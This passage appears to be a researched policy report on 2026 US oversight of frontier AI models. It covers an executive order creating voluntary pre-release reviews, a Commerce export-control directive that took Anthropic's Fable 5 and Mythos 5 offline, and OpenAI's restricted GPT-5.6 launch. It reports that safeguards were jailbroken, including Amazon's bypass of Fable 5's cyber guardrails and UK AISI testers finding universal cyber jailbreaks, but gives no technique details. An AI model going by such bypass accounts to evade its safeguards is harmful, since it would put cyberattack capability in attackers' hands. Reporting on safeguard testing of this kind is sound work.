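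Within a week the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on 11 May the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the announcement down but did not know why. The agreements seem to have survived, since analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, still counted all five in June.

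### What each side in the administration wanted

Officials disagreed about how much control the government should seek and which agency should exercise it. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process in which developers would release models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before it is sold, so this sounded like licensing. The same day Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026).

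TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting, describes the competing positions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them from China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but kept his influence, wanted as little regulation as possible. Wiles and Bessent favoured a voluntary arrangement to give the government a first look at new models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had to write something that both industry and the security agencies could accept.

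The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its leading role in testing. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models to spy agencies, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. But Kahn points out that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or the skill in advanced cyber operations that the security agencies had.

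The cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments used, and one source told Axios that this work had begun before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). After Mythos, the office turned to models that developers intended for general sale. From late April it met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, asked their representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and noted the wording the companies would not accept.

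### The draft that Trump withdrew

The draft that came out of these meetings leaked before the signing. Most of it concerned the government's own computer security. Its third section proposed a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners. It also contained a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing.

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday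 morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the draft, but he now told Trump that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers, and make it easy for a later administration to make the review mandatory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and that the order "could have been a blocker". Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also mentions another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend, but this fits poorly with what Trump said.

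The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary review. Musk's xAI had signed its agreement with CAISI only sixteen days earlier, so he presumably objected to this scheme more than to government testing in general. Semafor reports that people at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff were receptive to the opponents. Trump's supporters were divided too. That week more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him in an open letter to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

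The objections to the 90 days had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a participating developer would launch later than a rival that stayed out. They also cite a count of six model releases within three months, so several reviews might have run at once, and they doubt that CAISI had the staff for this. A source told Axios that nobody knew whether a developer could let allied governments run their own tests on its model during the American review.

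Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the draft worth signing. Without it, they argued, the government would keep getting access through private channels, on terms it set separately for each company. If a dangerous model then caused a crisis, the White House would have to improvise a response under heavy political pressure and would probably go too far. The dispute over access to Mythos supports the first part of this argument, because the administration was already influencing a release. Withdrawing the draft did not stop it from doing so again.

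### How the order came back

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross worked to revive the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, they had help from executives at several of the largest AI companies, who told the administration that it could not put the matter off forever because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump approved a revised text on the night of Monday 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed it that day without a ceremony.

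Very little had changed from the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The drafters of the review now also had to consult the commerce secretary.

A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). But that clause was already in the draft that Sacks had helped to stop (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The shorter period is the only clear concession in the signed text. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, thought that Sacks had won the battle over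 timing but "lost the war".

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the review of new models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, among others. CAISI, which the commerce secretary had designated as the industry's main point of contact for testing, does not appear in the text.

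Section 3(a) creates "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The same clause leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The wording is slightly ambiguous because the "determination" in the preceding sentence is the choice of a threshold, but most readers have taken it to also cover the designation of individual models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), for example, says the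 NSA will formally decide which systems qualify. The commerce secretary is not on the consultation list at this stage.

Section 3(b) deals with the voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design together with developers. Under it, a developer would be able to do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
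- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The joint choice of partners gives officials considerable influence. Early access to a model like Mythos lets a bank or a software company fix its systems before its competitors can. When the same idea appeared in the May draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use it to favour some companies over others. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, nevertheless repeats Wiles's line about not picking winners and losers.

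Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot use Section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but it may have that authority under other laws, and Section 5 leaves all existing legal powers intact. Defense One overstates the clause by taking it to mean that agencies may not impose such requirements at all. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both.

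### When the 30 days end

The order's 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". A developer that follows the framework would give its model first to the government, then to the trusted partners, and only later, if at all, to the public. Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Newsday, in an Associated Press story, wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release", and WIRED and Defense One made much the same mistake.

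Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the April announcement, so a 30-day review before they got access would have had to start around February. Anthropic had no plans for a public release, so a review period set to end at public release would never have begun. The order's drafters evidently had this kind of staged release in mind and wanted the government to see such a model before banks and software companies did.

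The order therefore gives the government more time than the headlines implied. The government can have the model to itself for up to 30 days and can presumably keep testing while the partners use it. But the partners have to wait, and they may include people who could help with the review. If a foreign testing body such as UK AISI counts as another trusted partner, it would also have to wait, so the question about allied governments remained after the period fell to 30 days.

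The order's maximum of 30 days for testing is close to the EU code of practice's minimum of 20 business days, which the code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Because the order sets no minimum, a developer could offer only a weekend of testing and still be within its terms.

### What the order leaves open

The order does not specify when the 30 days start. They could run from the day a developer asks whether its model is covered, the day the NSA answers, or the day the government's testers can first use the model. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's answer or for the choice of trusted partners. If the NSA took six weeks to answer, a developer would not know whether the review period had ended or had yet to begin. The order does not cover developers that want to release a model publicly without a partner stage.

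The arrangement also has no provision for a bad result. The testers might find that a model can break into power stations, and the developer might disagree or need three months to build a safeguard. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, since the arrangement is voluntary, but would know that the government could retaliate in other ways. The paper also doubts that the agencies have enough staff to test models well. CISA, for example, had lost a third of its workforce.

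The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation, and under Section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not be able to find out how close its model came to the threshold. A designation imposes no legal duties, and the developer can decline to take part, but a company would still find it hard to launch a model as planned after the NSA had told it the model was dangerous.

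The agencies had until the start of August to settle these points in the framework. They announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but they have not published it.

### First reactions

Some critics thought the order asked too little of developers. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Lennett, said the order is "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, was more favourable, arguing that the order provides a framework for workable regulation but should have made the review mandatory. The critics had some public support. In a May poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, so the exact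 figures deserve some caution.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubts that the order will change much. It points out that the major developers had already agreed to CAISI testing, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. It also finds it odd that the Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws while departments with more cybersecurity expertise only advise it.

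Others believed the government was preparing a licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including what models may output. Loesel (2026) had argued this more fully in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* in early May, when the plans first became public. He wrote that China began by requiring companies to register their algorithms and later withheld approval until it was satisfied with a model's political output. He argued that the American government could demand similar concessions if it could hold up a developer's revenue. Loesel preferred CAISI's voluntary tests, which needed no new powers.

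Loesel's worry depends little on the order's wording, since the White House had opposed the wider release of Mythos without any order. Sanders and Thierer could both be right, because the order did not guarantee the public that anyone would test a dangerous model or protect developers from officials who wanted to hold a model back.

Developers were mostly polite about the order. Anthropic called it "an important step" and offered to help carry it out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden noted that the order has no penalty for staying out, but warned that companies that did might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They suggested that developers get security clearances for their staff and consider adding up to 30 days to their release schedules.

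## June 2026: the order that took Anthropic's models offline

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. That Friday the Commerce Department told the company to keep both versions from foreign nationals, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either. The partners began to get Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

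### From the launch to the directive

Anthropic had expected people to attack Fable 5's safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of staff working on them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. The US government, UK AISI and private groups helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, though Anthropic thought somebody eventually would.

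Amazon prompted the directive by reporting that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a customer of Anthropic, a major investor in it and a supplier of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to raise a false alarm. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including other developers'. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the government acted and that officials judged the evidence sufficient.

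Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration held hours of talks early in the day to try to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says that in a 1 p.m. call the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Bessent, Lutnick (the commerce secretary) and Cairncross were among about six senior officials who spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over three calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat, and Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. The administration could have both held long talks and issued an ultimatum. It is less clear how much of the evidence Anthropic had seen when officials asked it to act.

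Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### Why everyone lost access

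Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing users' locations would not have been enough, because the export rules treat as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The ban therefore covered, for example, a French engineer in Chicago on a work visa. Users on business accounts were even harder to check, because a single customer may give access to thousands of people whom Anthropic never deals with.

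The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The company faced possible criminal penalties, so it could hardly leave the models running while it worked out who was allowed to use them.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes a stronger claim, that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. There is good evidence for the first part. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal before they turned to export controls. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The ban on foreigners was probably the most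 readily available legal tool. It is harder to establish whether officials knew in advance that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

### The government's reasons

Sacks gave the fullest public explanation the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the control "reluctantly" when he refused. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks quoted by IAPP, that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort".

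The officials' case is coherent. Anthropic had withheld the first Mythos in April because of what attackers could do with it. If officials believed the public could now get the same abilities through Fable, they had a reason to act within hours. They say they asked for voluntary action first. Amazon's warning had reached them only two days after the launch, so they could reasonably have expected other people to find gaps too.

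Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions another worry among officials, that China would copy the model by distillation (training another model on its answers). A better safeguard would deal with the bypass, and a few weeks' delay would help an agency patch its systems, but neither would do much about distillation, which can work through ordinary, harmless questions. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, so Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

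Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report, and concluded that the bypass did not give anyone Mythos's special abilities. It also warned that recalling every model with a similar weakness would halt almost all releases. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to downplay the problem. But it named the models it compared, so others can repeat the comparison, while officials described their evidence only in general terms.

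In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said CAISI handled such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI either disagreed with the directive or reached its view only after it was issued.

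### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend and spent the next two weeks going through the report with the government and Amazon. It then trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

Lutnick relaxed the control in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. Organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again without a licence. 9to5Mac puts the number of approved American institutions at more than 100. Approving whole organisations removed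 the need to check each user's nationality. It also meant that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June a third letter from Lutnick ended the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He used the word "approve" even though an order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

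Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release;
- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with CAISI for nearly two years. Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic and the government had disagreed about much the same things on 12 June, when they had no common measure.

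Lutnick made the formal decisions without using the review process in the June order. As the Brennan Center noted at the time, the order's classified tests did not yet exist. It's hard to tell how much the new classifier mattered compared with the commitments. The classifier closed one route, but Anthropic said openly that people would probably find others, so it does not fully explain why officials who had feared a cyber weapon were satisfied 18 days later.

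### What the law counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it cover goods, software and "technology", which means information, such as a jet engine design, that is needed to develop, produce or use another item. The information does not have to be on paper or physically carried out of the country to be covered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States by any means and "releasing" technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the rules treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the company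 has exported it to China. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing.

A foreign employee who works directly with a model's weights probably receives controlled technology, provided the weights are controlled. An ordinary user only sends requests and gets answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To apply the rules to that user, the department has to show either that using a model counts as receiving it or that the answers are themselves controlled technology.

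### How Commerce can instruct one company

The power to write to a single company comes from section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The section allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will help military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

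Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A company that receives one can apply for a licence, but the bureau starts with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also state everything it knows about the military-intelligence users involved, which makes little sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Applying for a licence was therefore of little use to Anthropic, which got its models back online by persuading Lutnick to change his instructions.

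Two of the usual legal protections also didn't apply, because section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions under the export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and court review. The department therefore didn't have to invite comments first, and anyone who objects is mostly limited to arguing that it violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, brought such a challenge on 23 June, when it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the control a week later.

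The department may have been unable to avoid one procedural requirement. Lutnick had also cited section 4817 of the export-control statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this section requires. They asked Lutnick eleven other questions, including which criteria would get the control lifted and who would decide. When Kessler testified in July, he explained why "is informed" letters can skip interagency review, but not why a control under section 4817 could.

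### Whether the directive was lawful

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal basis "facially plausible" three days after the directive. A model's weights fit the definition of technology well, and its answers might also qualify. If Fable told a user how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, the answer could count as information needed to develop that tool. The government can also point to distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models, so on this view a foreigner with enough access eventually gets something close to the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there is a public factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use Mythos,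 given what it can reportedly do.

The directive's breadth is the difficulty. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. Fear of Chinese or Russian spies may justify strict checks on who opens an account, but it hardly justifies banning a Canadian paralegal, unless the department can show that nothing narrower would keep the spies out.

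It is also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners access to software running on American servers was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export control, which it would have had little reason to do if the department already had that power.

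Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds to the distillation argument by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A patient person can work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude object code. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a conversation with Fable one. The argument about individual answers has another problem, because Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

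The department could have avoided some of these problems by putting the models on its control list. A Biden administration rule had created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could still publish a temporary listing with technical thresholds, which would at least let other developers know whether their models were covered.

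The department probably had the power to keep the weights away from foreign staff, and a fair argument for blocking users linked to the listed countries. Its case for cutting off every foreign user of a public chatbot was much weaker. But Anthropic switched the models off within about five hours, so the directive achieved its purpose long before a court could have reviewed it. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. That was a strange lesson to draw, since Anthropic says it worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

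### The dispute with the Defense Department

Many people doubted the government's motives because another department, the Defense Department, had been trying to punish Anthropic since February in a dispute over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

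Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which no commander would want to do during a battle. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it.

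The courts initially disagreed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, 2026). In April, an appeals court refused to pause the supply-chain label while it considered Anthropic's challenge. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in military procurement during a conflict (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

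On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The statute Hegseth had used concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which mainly argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. The department had retreated from that argument by the time of the ruling, and Lin found that Anthropic had no such access. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with the company on Mythos. She concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, although the department remained free to choose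 another supplier. Fortune (2026) expected the government to challenge the ruling.

Some evidence suggests that the June directive continued this dispute. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. But Sacks denied any connection, and much of what happened supports him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the officials who acted on it were mostly from departments that had been working with the company on Mythos. They lifted the control in under three weeks, whereas Hegseth had called his own decision final. On the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected partners, OpenAI also announced a restricted launch at the government's request, so Anthropic was no longer the only target.

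Fear of the model therefore explains the directive better than revenge does, although bad relations may well have made officials less patient with Amodei's objections. Lin's findings cannot settle the question because they concern what other officials did in February and March. She could examine the Defense Department's reasons because the Administrative Procedure Act required it to produce the record behind its decision. Export-control decisions are exempt from that requirement, so anyone who suspects the Commerce Department of bad faith will find it much harder to see what information Lutnick had on 12 June.

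## June and July 2026: OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6

On Friday 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic took its models offline, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations. Sol is the most powerful of the three versions, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had planned to release them to the public that day but held them back because the White House asked it to, although no law or order required it to agree. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public the next day.

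### What the government asked for

In its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that it was starting with a limited preview for "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, people defending computer networks and partners abroad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter in a post on X, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He called it "bad news" that the models were launching in preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

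When the request came, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect a limit of around 20 partners or a government check on each customer.

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. Neither has the power to stop a company from selling a product. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive against Anthropic, also spoke to Altman, on Wednesday 24 June. Accounts of the call differ. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says Lutnick wanted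 to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which follows reporting by The Information, says he advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* says he warned Altman not to release the model to the public without approval. In all three accounts, Lutnick wanted approval before a release, although the president had signed an order three weeks earlier disclaiming any such requirement.

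Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Sol was competitive with April's Mythos model while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not reach "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own.

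"Mythos-like" is also a poor guide to which models the government would hold back. UK AISI had found OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, almost as capable as Mythos, and officials had allowed its general release. In one of UK AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but Irregular, a private security lab, found the two models roughly level. The restriction also covered Luna, which scored below the already public GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges.

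### Who got access and who chose them

OpenAI's launch post mentions only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but the day before, Altman had told staff in a memo reported by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company later said it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Tom's Hardware describes the customers as "handpicked" by the government, which probably goes too far, since OpenAI seems to have drawn up the list, and officials could strike names from it.

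*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. Bloomberg reported that some access would run through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models (cited in Quartz, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries that officials could use secret lists like this to help their friends, for instance by giving one political party's national committee a new model before an election and withholding it from the other's. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.6, but outsiders can't check.

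### Thirteen days of testing

CAISI tested the models before the general release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Nobody has published what CAISI tested or what it found. OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's cyber evaluation. But the equivalent part of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release on 9 July, includes outside evaluations only from Irregular and UK AISI.

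Other testing had begun earlier and continued through the preview. From 3 June, four private organisations looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before the general release. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for jailbreaks automatically. The best jailbreak from this search initially let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

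UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these worked on long tasks, such as finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the testers expected to find more like them.

This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Fable 5, which the government forced offline although outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in it before launch. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because the company let the British testers read its monitoring system's reasoning and see live which messages the classifiers flagged, which a real attacker could not do. Officials may also have had evidence from CAISI that resolved their concerns. But from the public evidence, it would be hard to guess which of the two models the government would clear more quickly.

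Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. He did not name any of the changes, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). He said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". This process was fairly quick, but nobody outside it could understand it, because neither side has released the text of the request, the standard the models had to meet, CAISI's findings, the changes, or the name of the official who made the final decision.

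OpenAI and the government disagree about whether the government made a decision at all. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

### Why a request can be hard to refuse

If the White House official was right, OpenAI could have launched openly on 26 June. The company said it chose the preview instead because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

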